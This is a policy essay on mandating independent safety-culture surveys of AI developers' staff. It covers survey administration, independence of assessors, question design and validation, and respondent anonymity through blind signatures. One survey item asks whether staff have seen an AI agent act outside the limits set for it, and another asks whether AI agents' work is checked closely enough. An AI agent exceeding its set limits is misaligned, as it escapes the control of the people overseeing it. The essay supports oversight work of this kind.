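California has surveyed utility workers through a state-hired contractor since 2021. Assembly Bill 1054, passed in 2019 after power lines had started deadly wildfires, required a yearly safety culture assessment of each privately owned electricity company. Under section 8389 of the Public Utilities Code, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved the process, and a separate department, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety), carried it out. The assessment combines a workforce survey with interviews, documents and, at the three largest utilities, a questionnaire in which managers rate their own company.

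Energy Safety's *Safety Culture Assessment* (2021) of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one of the three, shows how the first round worked. Energy Safety hired DEKRA, a safety consultancy, which adapted its own diagnostic questionnaire and cut it to 30 statements. Workers rated each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". DEKRA told PG&E to send the survey to every class of employee directly involved in preventing wildfires. PG&E decided which classes those were and distributed the survey itself. Staff had 15 working days to respond.

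At PG&E, 1,572 of the 7,800 employees working on wildfire prevention answered the survey. That 20% response rate was lower than at the other two large utilities. At PG&E's contractors, 165 of an estimated 9,000 workers answered, or 1.8%, but this is not a reliable response rate because the contractors chose which workers received the survey and did not tell DEKRA how many they had chosen. Even at 20%, the views of most staff are unknown. If 65% of the PG&E employees who responded had answered favourably, the true score for all 7,800 could have been anything from 13% to 93%, a range twice as wide as the example company's.

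PG&E also picked the 17 employees whom DEKRA interviewed. Some frontline workers still said in the interviews that upper management did not hear them, although survey respondents had been positive about discussing wildfire hazards with leaders. The two groups may have differed, or people may admit to more in a 90-minute conversation than on a form. The regulator had an independent contractor but let the company decide whom the contractor reached. An AI survey law could avoid this by requiring developers to give the administrator a full list of covered staff, including contractors, so that it could invite everyone directly.

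Energy Safety sent PG&E the draft report and gave it two weeks to correct errors of fact. PG&E proposed no corrections, and the published report included its written response. AI companies could have the same right to correct errors and reply without gaining any power over the conclusions.

The method changed little over the next two years. The draft of CPUC's *Resolution SPD-6* (2022), on the 2023 round, kept the same 30 statements so that Energy Safety could compare results from year to year. It has Energy Safety select a third party to run the survey, so that the company does not unduly influence the answers. It also provides for planning meetings with each utility to identify the right workers, as in 2021 and 2022, so utilities kept some say in who was surveyed. The main addition was that each utility had to report what it had done about the previous year's recommendations. Managers'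 self-ratings were harder to compare, because in 2022 Energy Safety renamed all four levels of their scale, changing the top one from "who we are" to "citizenship".

Energy Safety's *Safety Culture Assessments* lists nine utilities in the 2024 round, up from eight in the first. PG&E (2026) reports that Energy Safety issued its 2024 assessment only on 19 December 2025, with four recommendations. By then the Legislature had dropped the yearly cycle. Since September 2025, the wildfire assessment has had to take place at least once every two years, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 8386.2*. Under Section 8389, a utility must now agree to carry out the recommendations to get its yearly safety certificate, according to FindLaw.

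Energy Safety, not the utilities, signed the contract with DEKRA. The CPUC's draft for 2023 approves no costs and leaves a utility's reasonable costs of complying with its wildfire plan to the proceedings in which the commission decides what customers pay. The CPUC also oversees a second, broader safety culture assessment. An independent evaluator must carry it out, and the utility may not pass the cost on to its customers. The commission can enforce that ban because it controls electricity prices. No regulator controls what AI developers charge, so a legislature cannot decide whether their customers or their investors pay in the end, but it can decide whether the developer pays the assessor directly.

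CPUC (2026) plans that broader assessment every four years, with the utilities evaluating themselves in each of the years between. Two state bodies therefore assess the same companies' safety culture using different methods, and several regulators could soon do the same with AI developers.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger protection of employees in AI. In 2026, without the employers' help, it invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer a survey. A core stage takes about five minutes and an optional second stage about ten. Both cover the concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. Anyone willing to say more can book an interview. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University,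 whose ethics board approved its structure and questions.

The survey runs on LimeSurvey, a questionnaire tool, and AIWI promises "no IP tracking, no cookies, no metadata collection". It stores any contact details separately from the answers, advises people to use their own device on a private network, and lets them skip any question, including the one about their employer.

Without a staff list, AIWI uses four checks on whether respondents really work at these companies. It recruits through "verified entry points", which give a first indication of who respondents are. It monitors metadata on how they complete the survey, along with inconsistent movement between pages. It includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. When the survey closes, it removes conflicting answers that suggest bad faith.

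These checks are hard to reconcile with the promises. AIWI may mean that it records only how the form was filled in and collects no metadata about a person's device, but a nervous employee cannot tell. An entry point that helps to confirm someone's employer may also reveal it, even if the person skips the question about where they work. Trivia would keep out casual pranksters but not someone who recently left the company or an insider who answers five times. Deleting suspicious answers is sensible, but AIWI should publish its deletion rule before seeing the answers, or critics could say that it threw out the ones it disliked.

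An administrator with a full staff list could send each person a link that works once, which would make the trivia unnecessary. It could also report a response rate, which AIWI cannot do because it doesn't know what share of staff it reached. If 300 people answered its survey, they might all be worried employees or they might be a fair cross-section of staff at the six companies.

AIWI does not compare or rank companies, and it tells staff that making their employer look better or worse will therefore neither help nor hurt it. This removes one motive for slanting answers. Rankings would be unreliable anyway, because respondents need not name their employer. Without company comparisons, however, a regulator could not use the results to decide which company to inspect. A mandated survey that scored companies would give staff a reason to slant their answers again, so the administrator would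 need other defences, such as a high response rate, against campaigns to raise or lower a score.

AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

An outside organisation also has opinions of its own. AIWI works with others to oppose federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Karl Koch of AIWI co-wrote *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which urges Congress to broaden protection for AI workers who report dangers, and an October article in Fortune that accused OpenAI of policing its safety staff instead of its own behaviour. Employees who feel badly treated may trust AIWI more because of such articles, but executives who receive a poor result from it, and legislators who already disagree with it, will find its results easier to dismiss. A statute could let outside surveys continue and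 use them as a check on the official one. If the official survey found staff content while an outside one kept collecting detailed accounts of fear, the regulator would have reason to examine how the official survey reached people.

### What a reader must know about a sample

In October 2026 the news site Tech.co published *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), which described a poll by Movchan Agency. In the poll, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing their shares in the company. 72% also said they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability.

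The 82% figure is alarming, but its meaning depends first on the wording of the question. The headline mentions only safety, but the concern could also be about capability or accuracy. Someone who let a colleague exaggerate a chatbot's accuracy would therefore count alongside someone who hid a dangerous test result. The question as reported also sets no time limit, so a single incident years ago would count.

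Readers also need to know which group each percentage describes. Mousicos reports that 54% had kept quiet more than once. If that is a share of all respondents, another 28% had done so only once. If it is a share of those who had ever kept quiet, 44% of all respondents had done so more than once. Similarly, the 42% who feared blacklisting would be 34% of all respondents if the pollster put that question only to people who had kept quiet.

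A survey's accuracy also depends on how many people respond and how the pollster found them. With 50 randomly chosen respondents, the usual margin of error around 82% is about eleven points either way, and with 500 it is about three. But the margin covers only the chance differences between a random sample and the whole staff. Suppose 900 of the example company's 3,000 staff, or 30%, have ever kept quiet about a concern. A pollster uses social media to advertise a survey about staying silent at work. People who have kept quiet are more likely to respond, so 450 of the 900 reply, but only 100 of the other 2,100 do. The pollster then reports that 450 of 550 respondents, or 82%, have stayed silent. The calculated margin of error is three points, but the estimate is 52 points too high.

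The real poll may have been far more careful than this. To judge it, a reader would need to know which employers the respondents worked for, since "AI workers" could mean staff at OpenAI or at any firm that sells a chatbot. The reader would also need to know how Movchan recruited and paid them and verified their jobs, how many people it invited, and when it ran the poll. The administrator of a mandated survey can report most of this in a few lines beside each score, because it has a staff list and sends the invitations itself.

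### When a company pays its own assessor

A survey firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to please the company that awards it. The firm can do this without committing fraud, by scheduling the survey just after bonuses, accepting a narrow definition of covered staff, or skipping the last reminder. The problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few customers. A firm that surveys six developers and offends one could lose a sixth of its income, and the other five would know why it lost the contract. The Illinois audits have the same weakness.

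Some of the best evidence on who should choose the surveyor comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions, and these firms often reported illegal emissions as just within the limit. In a randomised trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the system for about half the factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and having other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Survey answers would also be harder to check than emissions, because a regulator cannot ask a worried employee the same question twice under the same conditions.

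With a levy, the regulator collects money from all covered companies and pays the administrator, so no company can withhold a fee. But dividing the bill by headcount would reward companies for leaving staff off their lists, which is the omission the regulator most wants to prevent. If the survey costs $1.2 million and the developers have 20,000 covered staff between them, the levy would be $60 a person. The example company would pay $180,000 and could save $30,000 by leaving out 500 people. The regulator can avoid this by charging by revenue, with a minimum fee for laboratories that have raised billions but sell little.

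Under assignment, the regulator chooses the survey firm instead of the company. If there are several approved firms, the regulator can allocate them by lot. If there is a single contractor, the regulator has already chosen it. A levy without assignment is a weak remedy, because a company that still picks the firm can reward a lenient one with repeat business, even if it doesn't pay the firm directly.

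Replacing the survey firm every few years limits how close it becomes to the companies it surveys. Rotation helps less where those companies choose the firm, since the next firm also wants to be chosen. It can also make results harder to compare from year to year, because a new firm may send invitations differently or use different software. The regulator can reduce this problem by owning the questions, the method and the past results. In California, the survey statements came from DEKRA's own questionnaire. Using a contractor's questionnaire is a convenient way to start, but it could make changing contractors difficult later if the firm keeps the rights to it.

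These remedies help protect the survey from the company but not from the regulator, which may want low scores to justify a larger budget or high scores to prove its own success. Publishing the method before the survey opens makes either kind of pressure easier to spot. Administrators may also have a business interest in the results. For example, a consultancy that runs the survey and sells safety culture training gains from bad scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of AI companies disclose financial ties and that people observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. Both rules would also suit survey administrators.

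### Duties to write into the statute

The survey will work only if companies cooperate and their staff believe they are allowed to answer. Staff have more reason to doubt this since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two days after its president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) reports that one of the three had been a contact for independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. They deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now hesitate to open a questionnaire from an outside body.

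Existing law may not reassure employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who reports in a survey that her manager discourages complaints would fall far short of that threshold. The statute mandating the survey should therefore protect employees who answer it, whatever they say.

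A company's duties would be to:

- give the administrator a list of all covered staff by a fixed date, including contractors, with work addresses and teams, and have a senior officer certify that it is complete;
- send staff a short notice in the regulator's words, explaining that the survey is voluntary and independent, and refrain from suggesting answers;
- let the administrator's messages through its filters and allow staff to answer during working hours, on any device;
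- treat answers as permitted under every confidentiality agreement, and never retaliate or try to find out who answered or what they wrote;
- pay the levy, and limit its comments on draft results to errors of fact.

The administrator's duties would be to:

- invite everyone on the list itself, with the same wording, dates and reminders for every company;
- publish how many people it invited, how many answered and how many answers it removed, with the rule it applied;
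- keep individual answers from both the company and the regulator, and delete the staff list after each round;
- disclose its financial ties to developers, and accept no other work from them during the contract or for a period before and after it;
- report any attempt to influence the results.

The regulator can check the company's part with little effort. It can compare the number of employees on the list with the headcount in payroll tax returns, though not the number of contractors. To test delivery, it can ask 50 people chosen at random from the list whether the invitation arrived. If the company's filters had blocked it for one person in ten, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%.

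## Choosing the questions that every company's staff must answer

An independent administrator with a full staff list still cannot compare two companies that ask different questions. Small differences in wording can change results a lot. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 54% of Americans in one poll wanted their government to forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% of a similar group said it should not allow them. One AI developer might ask whether staff feel comfortable discussing concerns with their team, while another might ask whether they can raise a safety concern without harming their careers. The first developer would probably score higher even if staff at both were equally afraid to speak up.

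The order of the questions matters too. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from communist countries. When this question came first, 36% said yes, but 73% did when it followed a question about whether communist countries should admit American reporters. A company that opened its survey with questions about a popular training week could expect more favorable answers to the questions that followed.

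The answers a form offers have a similar effect. At the example company, 270 of the 1,800 respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, and the favourable score was 65%. If the form had offered no neutral answer and those 270 had split evenly, the score would have been 72.5%. A "don't know" option can raise the score by a similar amount. If 180 of the 270 chose it and the company left them out of the calculation, the score would be 1,170 out of 1,620, or 72%.

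For about twenty years, most US federal agencies relied on the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran for them. In November 2026 OPM ended it with a rule requiring each agency to run its own survey with ten core questions, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal employee viewpoint survey ends* (2026), which relays an account by an association of federal employees. In Federal News Network's *OPM’s overhauls to FEVS pose both opportunities and risks, workforce experts say* (2026), Sydney Heimbrock of Qualtrics, which sells survey software, welcomed the chance for agencies to ask about their own workforces. Peter Bonner, a former OPM official, called the change "long overdue" but doubted that many agencies still had the analysts to do it well.

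Ten shared questions will not by themselves make the agencies' results comparable. Each agency may survey everyone or only a sample, send anonymous or individual links, and choose its own demographic questions, according to the Federal News Network commentary *What the OPM memo means for the future of the FEVS* (2026). The Partnership for Public Service (2026), a non-profit that works to improve the federal government, told OPM that comparison would probably be impossible without common timing, sampling and weighting. When OPM reviewed the surveys that agencies submitted for 2007, it also found that their use of the prescribed questions and answer choices was one of three main problem areas. A law on AI developers should therefore set the wording, order and answer choices, and have one administrator build a single form for every company.

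### A core, a rotating module and company questions

A single fixed form would miss problems that only one company has, and it could not keep up with new ones. The questionnaire could therefore have three parts:

- a core of 15 questions that every respondent sees first, in the same order;
- a module of about five questions, which the regulator changes each year and puts to every company;
- up to ten questions that the company writes, which come last.

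The regulator could use the module to ask about recent events. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, it might have asked how staff keep models contained during tests. Repeating a module every three years or so would still show a trend. The company's questions come last so that they cannot influence the answers that regulators compare, and the administrator reports their results separately. The company could ask about its own tools or repeat questions from an older internal survey.

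A federal regulator would have to plan the module early. OPM told agencies that any question beyond the required ten needs a further review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and the Partnership for Public Service expects this review to add months or deter agencies from adding questions. The Partnership suggests that OPM get approval for a larger set of questions from which agencies can choose. An AI regulator could likewise get 30 questions approved at once and choose five of them after an accident.

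The law should also cap the total number of questions. The federal survey had grown to about 100 by 2024, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks to decentralize, revise governmentwide federal employee survey* (2026). With a cap of 30, a company or regulator that wants to add a question to a full survey has to remove one.

### What staff have seen, what they think and what they predict

Staff can report events they have witnessed, give opinions about their workplace, or predict what will happen. A regulator can draw different conclusions from each.

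| Type | Example | A result can support | It cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Have you seen anyone cut a planned safety test short to meet a date? | A request for the company's test records | How many tests anyone cut short |
| Opinion | Safety testers have enough authority to delay a release. | Comparison of safety climate between companies and years | That anyone has overruled the testers |
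| Forecast | How likely is a serious accident with one of our models within two years? | A picture of what worries staff | The real probability, or which company is safest |

Observations are the most useful to an inspector, but they need careful counting. If 90 people at the example company say that they saw someone cut a test short, they might all have seen the same test. The percentage also depends on who could have seen one. If only 600 of the 1,800 respondents work close enough to testing, 90 is 15% of them but 5% of all respondents. Using the percentage of all respondents would make a company with fewer testers look better for that reason alone. Each question about observations therefore needs the answer "I was not in a position to see this", and the administrator should calculate the percentage from everyone else. The question also needs a fixed starting date, such as 1 January, because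 people tend to remember older events as recent.

Forecasting questions do not belong in the core. Staff at a company that studies dangers closely may give higher estimates of danger than staff elsewhere, and ranking companies on these answers would make the more careful employer look worse. The poll that xAI once considered would have consisted entirely of forecasting questions.

Opinion questions have a milder form of the same problem, since staff with high standards judge their employer more harshly. Gary King and colleagues found a partial remedy in 2004. In their surveys, Chinese respondents rated their own say in politics higher than Mexicans did, although Mexico was far more democratic. They also asked everyone to rate short descriptions of invented people, and when they used those ratings to adjust for different standards, the order reversed. An AI survey could describe an invented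 company where a tester asks for another week and gets two days, then ask how much authority that tester has. If one developer's staff rated the tester's authority lower than other developers' staff did, the administrator could adjust for their stricter standards. But these descriptions take time to read, so they would suit an occasional module better than the core.

### Two bad questions and their repair

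A drafter might start with the question "Have you ever stayed silent about a safety concern because you feared retaliation?" It sets no time period and asks about three things at once: having a concern, staying silent, and the reason for staying silent. Someone who never noticed a problem would answer no, and so would someone who noticed one and reported it. A company whose staff notice nothing would therefore score as well as one whose staff always speak up.

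Asking in steps fixes this. Respondents first say whether they have had a safety concern since 1 January. Those who have had one then say what they did about the most serious one. A module can ask those who told nobody why they kept quiet.

The agree-or-disagree statement "The time allowed for safety testing is reasonable" would also be a poor question. A tester might disagree because the time is too short, and a product manager because testing takes too long. The federal survey's statement "My workload is reasonable" had a similar flaw, and OPM proposed in July to remove it. The Partnership for Public Service argues that OPM should instead have reworked it to ask whether staff have too little work, are near capacity or have an unsustainable amount. The AI version could ask how much time the last release left for safety testing, with answers from "far too little" to "far too much". Since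 the best answer is in the middle, the administrator should publish the share of staff who chose either of the "too little" answers, not a favourable score.

### A model core

The form should begin with definitions. A safety concern is a worry that the company's models, or the way it builds, tests, guards or uses them, could seriously harm people. A release is the first time anyone outside the development team uses a model, inside or outside the company, so internal use before a public launch counts. A planned safety test is one that the company's framework or a written test plan calls for. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, schedules quick tests each time effective computing power doubles, after each later phase of training, and before new teams get access or the model gets new tools.

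The core begins with six opinion questions, because asking about incidents first could influence the opinions staff give. Each of the six has five possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

| Opinion | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| 1. I can raise a safety concern without harming my career here. | Fear of retaliation can stop a report before any channel records it. |
| 2. I know how to report a safety concern to someone outside my own line of management. | Staff cannot use a channel they do not know about. |
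| 3. I know what [title of the company's safety framework] requires in my own work. | Staff who do not know the rules can neither follow them nor notice a breach. |
| 4. The people who test our models for safety have enough authority to delay a release. | Testing protects nobody if managers can ignore the results. |
| 5. When AI agents do work for my team, people check it closely enough to catch serious mistakes. | Agents can do more work than their supervisors have time to read. |
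| 6. I expect the company to act on the results of this survey. | Staff who expect nothing to change may stop answering. |

"Don't know" should be offered only where staff may not know the answer. OPM's *Personnel Management in Agencies* (2006), the regulation that first set the federal survey questions, omitted the option on topics such as pay, where every employee should have a view. The question about careers should omit it for the same reason. The questions about testers and AI agents need the option, and staff who choose it should stay in the calculation so that "don't know" answers cannot raise the score.

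The other nine questions ask what has happened since 1 January. Those marked with an asterisk also offer the answer "I was not in a position to see this".

| Observation | Answers | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Have you had a safety concern? | Yes; no | It separates staff with nothing to report from staff who keep quiet. |
| 8. What did you do about the most serious one? | Told my manager; used another channel; told nobody | It shows which channels staff use in practice. |
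| 9. What happened after you raised it? | The company fixed it; someone explained why not; still under review; I heard nothing; someone pressed me to drop it | Staff may stop reporting if nobody replies. |
| 10. Have you seen anyone, yourself included, suffer at work for raising a safety concern?* | Yes; no | It checks fear against experience. |
| 11. How much time did the last release you worked on leave for safety testing? | Far too little; too little; about right; too much; far too much; I did not work on one | It measures deadline pressure before anyone breaks a rule. |
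| 12. Have you seen anyone shorten, postpone or skip a planned safety test to meet a date?* | Yes; no | An inspector can compare the answers with test records. |
| 13. Did a safety objection change or delay a release you worked on? | Yes; no, although someone objected; nobody objected; I did not work on one | It shows whether safety staff use their authority. |
| 14. Have you seen anyone bypass a security rule that protects models or restricted systems?* | Yes; no | Thieves could run a stolen model without the company's safeguards. |
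| 15. Have you seen an AI agent act outside the limits that people had set for it?* | Yes; no | It can reveal problems that nobody has reported as incidents. |

Some answers can be interpreted only alongside others. If few people have seen retaliation but many fear it, the fear may come from an old story, or it may be so strong that nobody speaks up and so nobody is punished. Asking staff whether they had a concern and told nobody helps to distinguish these cases. Similarly, if respondents at one company say that nobody objected to any release all year, either the releases were unusually good or people kept their objections to themselves.

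The questions about testers' authority collect information that companies' documents often lack. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks and found that the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and that it was often unclear who could make or veto a final decision. Staff may believe testers have an authority that nobody has ever used, so the core questions cover both whether testers could delay a release and whether an objection has ever delayed one.

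Inspectors can also use staff answers to check a company's own reports. Once a signatory has placed a model on the market, the European Code requires it to assess at least once a year whether it has followed its own framework, and to include any times it didn't and the reasons. If a company lists none, but 15% of the staff in a position to know say they have seen someone skip a planned test, an inspector would have good reason to ask for the test records.

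Observation questions partly measure conduct against the company's own rules, and careful wording cannot change that. Staff cannot report that planned tests were skipped if the company has no test plan, or that AI agents exceeded their limits if it sets none. The questions on testing time and on checking agents' work offset this a little, because staff can answer them unfavourably whatever the company's rules are. The regulator should still read those rules alongside the company's scores.

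The question about acting on results is adapted from one in the federal survey, which asked whether staff believed the results would improve their agency. The Partnership for Public Service found that agencies that scored higher on the federal question also had higher response rates. This may be because responsive managers encourage staff to answer, or because staff who are content at work both answer more surveys and think better of their managers. In July, OPM proposed removing the question from the federal survey.

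### How researchers validated an older questionnaire

Safety researchers have tested such questions for decades. One widely used instrument is the Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire, which Pete Kines and colleagues published in 2011. It has 50 statements on seven themes, three about management and four about the work group. Each statement has four possible answers, none of them neutral. The statements cover, for example, whether management insists on safety rules when the schedule is tight and whether fear of punishment discourages staff from reporting near misses.

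The team drew its statements from theory and earlier studies, then tested versions of the questionnaire in four studies across the Nordic countries, in each country's own language. They checked whether answers on the same theme moved together, as they should if the statements measure one thing. They also found that scores differed between workplaces and not just between individuals. Workers who gave their workplace a higher score also reported more motivation to work safely and safer behaviour. This last result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same workers rated their workplace and reported their own motivation and behaviour in one sitting, and a contented worker may mark everything highly.

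In an earlier study, published in 1980, Dov Zohar surveyed workers at 20 Israeli factories and, as an outside check, asked experienced safety inspectors to rank the factories. The rankings broadly agreed with the survey scores. But when R. L. Brown and H. Holmes put his questions to American production workers in 1986, the answers fell into three themes rather than the eight Zohar had found. A questionnaire that works in one setting may therefore need to be validated again in another. AI developers differ greatly from factories because the people a model could harm are mostly outside the company, not the workers themselves.

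An AI regulator could repeat Zohar's check, but with only six developers, two rankings would need a correlation of about 0.89 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing teams within companies would give more data. For the observation questions, it matters little whether the answers correlate with each other, because a company may have excellent security and hurried testing. It would be better to compare what staff reported with records. Whether scores also predict accidents would need a separate test.

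### Testing whether a question means the same everywhere

Before the first survey, the administrator should interview 15 to 20 people at each company, including testers, engineers, security staff and contractors. Interviewees answer each draft question aloud and explain what they had in mind. The administrator then tries the questions on several hundred people per company and looks for answers that the interviews could help explain.

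A draft survey item might read "I know what the company's safety framework requires in my own work." Stelling and colleagues list more than half a dozen names for these documents, including "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy". In a hypothetical example, one company, Alder, calls its document the Safety Framework, while another, Birch, calls it the Responsible Scaling Policy and also has a well-known rulebook on what its chatbot may say. In the interviews, 18 of 20 people at Alder think of the right document, but 11 of 20 at Birch think of the chatbot rulebook.

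In a trial with 600 respondents at each company, 55% answer favourably at Alder and 74% at Birch. Birch's staff might be more positive about everything. To test this, the administrator divides each company's respondents into three groups of 200, based on their answers to the other opinion questions, and compares similar people across the two companies.

| Answers to the other opinion questions | Favourable at Alder | Favourable at Birch |
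|---|---|---|
| Mostly unfavourable | 40% | 61% |
| Mixed | 55% | 74% |
| Mostly favourable | 70% | 87% |

Birch is 17 to 21 points ahead in every group, so general cheerfulness does not explain the gap. Statisticians call this differential item functioning, which means that people with otherwise similar views answer a question differently depending on where they work. The figures alone cannot show the cause. The gap would be real if Birch trained its staff better on the right document, but the interviews suggest that many of them had the wrong document in mind.

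To fix this, the form can insert each company's title for its policy and a short description: "I know what the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, requires in my own work." Suppose that in a second trial Alder scores 56% and Birch 52%. The wording now differs slightly between companies, but staff at both are answering the same question. The rules should therefore allow the administrator to insert a company's own titles but forbid any other changes to the wording for individual companies.

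If Birch's staff read every opinion question too generously, the administrator would sort them into the wrong groups, and the statistical test might show no gap. The interviews should therefore come first.

### Changing a question without breaking the series

The core of the federal survey shrank from 45 questions to 16. Of the original 45, which OPM prescribed from 2007, 40 were about work and five were demographic. The regulation contained the answer choices, and it defined eight terms, including "manager" and "work unit", after an agency pointed out that staff might not know what they meant. OPM (2016) made the cut in a second rule, which took effect in April 2017. Members of Congress had protested when a draft proposed only 11 questions, as FedSmith's *Lawmakers concerned about proposal to limit number of FEVS questions* (2016) reported.

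In February 2026 the regulation, 5 CFR part 250 subpart C, still prescribed 16 questions, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. But it no longer listed answer choices, and it defined only the term "agency". The Partnership for Public Service notes that the term "senior leaders", used in optional questions, had no consistent definition.

In July 2026 OPM proposed ten questions, keeping four of the 16, rewording one, dropping eleven and adding five. It retained the question closest to the purpose of an AI survey, which asks whether staff can report a suspected breach of the law "without fear of reprisal". It is unclear whether that question is in the final ten, because NJTODAY.NEWS's summary of them covers goals, accountability, recognition, advancement, empowerment and feedback but does not mention reprisal.

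Changing 12 of 16 questions at once, after a year with no survey, makes it very hard to link the old results to the new. *Agencies face a push to send out required federal employee survey* (Sandiford, 2026) reports that OPM has matched its new questions to the previous 16. The matching helps readers find the nearest equivalent, but it doesn't show how many points the new wording adds to or takes off a score. Even a small edit can matter. OPM proposed adding "clearly" to "Managers communicate the goals of the organization", and staff whose managers communicate often but badly could agree with the old version and disagree with the new one.

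An AI regulator could avoid this by following a few rules:

- It changes core questions only every third year, and no more than three at a time.
- In the year of a change, the administrator gives the old wording to a random half of each company's respondents and the new wording to the rest, and publishes both results.
- An entirely new question goes at the end of the core, so that the earlier questions keep their order.
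- The regulator may suspend a faulty question at any time, but a replacement has to go through the same split.

Suppose the example company gives each version to 900 people, and 65% answer the old wording favourably but only 58% the new one. Because staff are assigned a version at random, the usual margin of error applies, and the new wording lowers the score by seven points, give or take about 4.5. Pooling 12,000 respondents across all developers would shrink the margin to less than two points, although the effect of a new wording may differ between companies. Next year's score on the new wording would be compared with this year's 58%, so a score of 60% would be a rise of two points.

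### Statute, regulation or technical standard

If the statute set the questions' exact wording, a regulator could not quietly drop an embarrassing question. But fixing a question that staff at one company misread would take a new law, and each state sharing the survey would have to pass one. If a technical standard set the wording instead, a committee of experts could revise it in months. The developers would probably supply many of those experts, though, and could soften the questions that their own staff answer.

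For the federal survey, Congress listed the topics in the statute and told OPM to prescribe the questions by regulation. This let OPM add definitions when an agency asked for them, but it also let OPM propose dropping the questions on job satisfaction without a vote in Congress. The Partnership for Public Service argues that the new set of questions no longer covers some of the topics in the statute, including employee satisfaction and professional development. It can make that argument only because Congress listed the topics, but the argument may change little because agencies that skip the survey face no clear penalty.

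The federal law was also too narrow. In 2005 a commenter on OPM's draft regulation asked the office to make agencies act on their survey results. OPM replied in the final regulation of 2006 that the law authorised it only to prescribe questions. It also rejected requests to set a common survey period, saying that agencies needed flexibility, and to require agencies to weight their results, which it considered a burden.

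An AI statute should therefore list the topics, including fear of retaliation, set the rules for changing questions, and give the regulator explicit power over the order of the questions, the answer choices, the dates and the survey method. The regulation should print every core question, with its definitions and answer choices, after a public consultation open to staff as well as companies. A technical standard can cover the interviews and statistical tests, where errors are easier to correct and companies have less to gain from weak rules. If California, New York and Illinois share a survey, each state's regulation should print the same dated text, so that no state changes a question before the others agree.

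## Protecting staff from identification, pressure and retaliation

Carefully worded questions achieve little if staff expect their manager to find out what they answered. The staff with the most useful information are often the easiest to recognise. If a manager cut short a planned test in March, perhaps five people know about it, and the manager knows who they are. A mandate therefore has to make answers hard to trace, prohibit managers from trying to influence the answers, and provide a remedy for staff whose employer punishes them for what they said.

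### Anonymous and confidential surveys

In an anonymous survey, nobody can link an answer to a person, whereas in a confidential one the administrator can but has promised not to use or reveal the link. Large official surveys are usually confidential. In England's NHS staff survey, for example, each questionnaire carries a number that lets the contractor see who has replied and remind the rest.

Confidentiality depends on the administrator's honesty, its computer security and the courts. A developer contesting a penalty could ask a judge to order the administrator to hand over names. A statute can forbid such orders, but a later legislature could repeal the ban. An anonymous survey collects no names to hand over, but the administrator can't follow up with someone who has described an urgent danger.

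The simplest anonymous survey uses one open link, which anybody can use any number of times. If ten angry employees of the example company each sent in 30 extra unfavourable answers, its score would fall from 65% to 56% (1,170 favourable answers out of 2,100). Contented employees or a manager could raise the score in the same way. A personal link that works only once prevents this, but the administrator's computer can then store a name beside every answer.

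### One-time codes

One-time codes can check that a respondent works for the company without recording what that person answered. One organisation, the administrator, holds the staff list and sends the invitations, while a separate one, the collector, runs the website that receives the answers.

1. The administrator sends everyone on the staff list a personal invitation.
2. The employee opens it on a private phone or computer. A program on the page picks a long random number, the code, and disguises it before sending it to the administrator.
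3. The administrator checks that this person has not drawn a code before, adds a digital signature to the disguised number and ticks off the name.
4. The employee's device removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, although the administrator has never seen the code.
5. A day or more later, the employee enters the code on the collector's website. The collector checks the signature, accepts one set of answers per code, and stores them without the time or the network address.
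6. When the survey closes, the collector deletes the codes and passes the answers to the administrator, which calculates the results.

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed this kind of signature, called a blind signature, in 1982. The administrator publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time, gives back the original number. The device picks a random number *r*, multiplies its code *m* by *r*ᵉ, and sends the result. The administrator raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r*. The device divides by *r* to get the signature, *m*ᵈ. The collector raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that the result is *m*.

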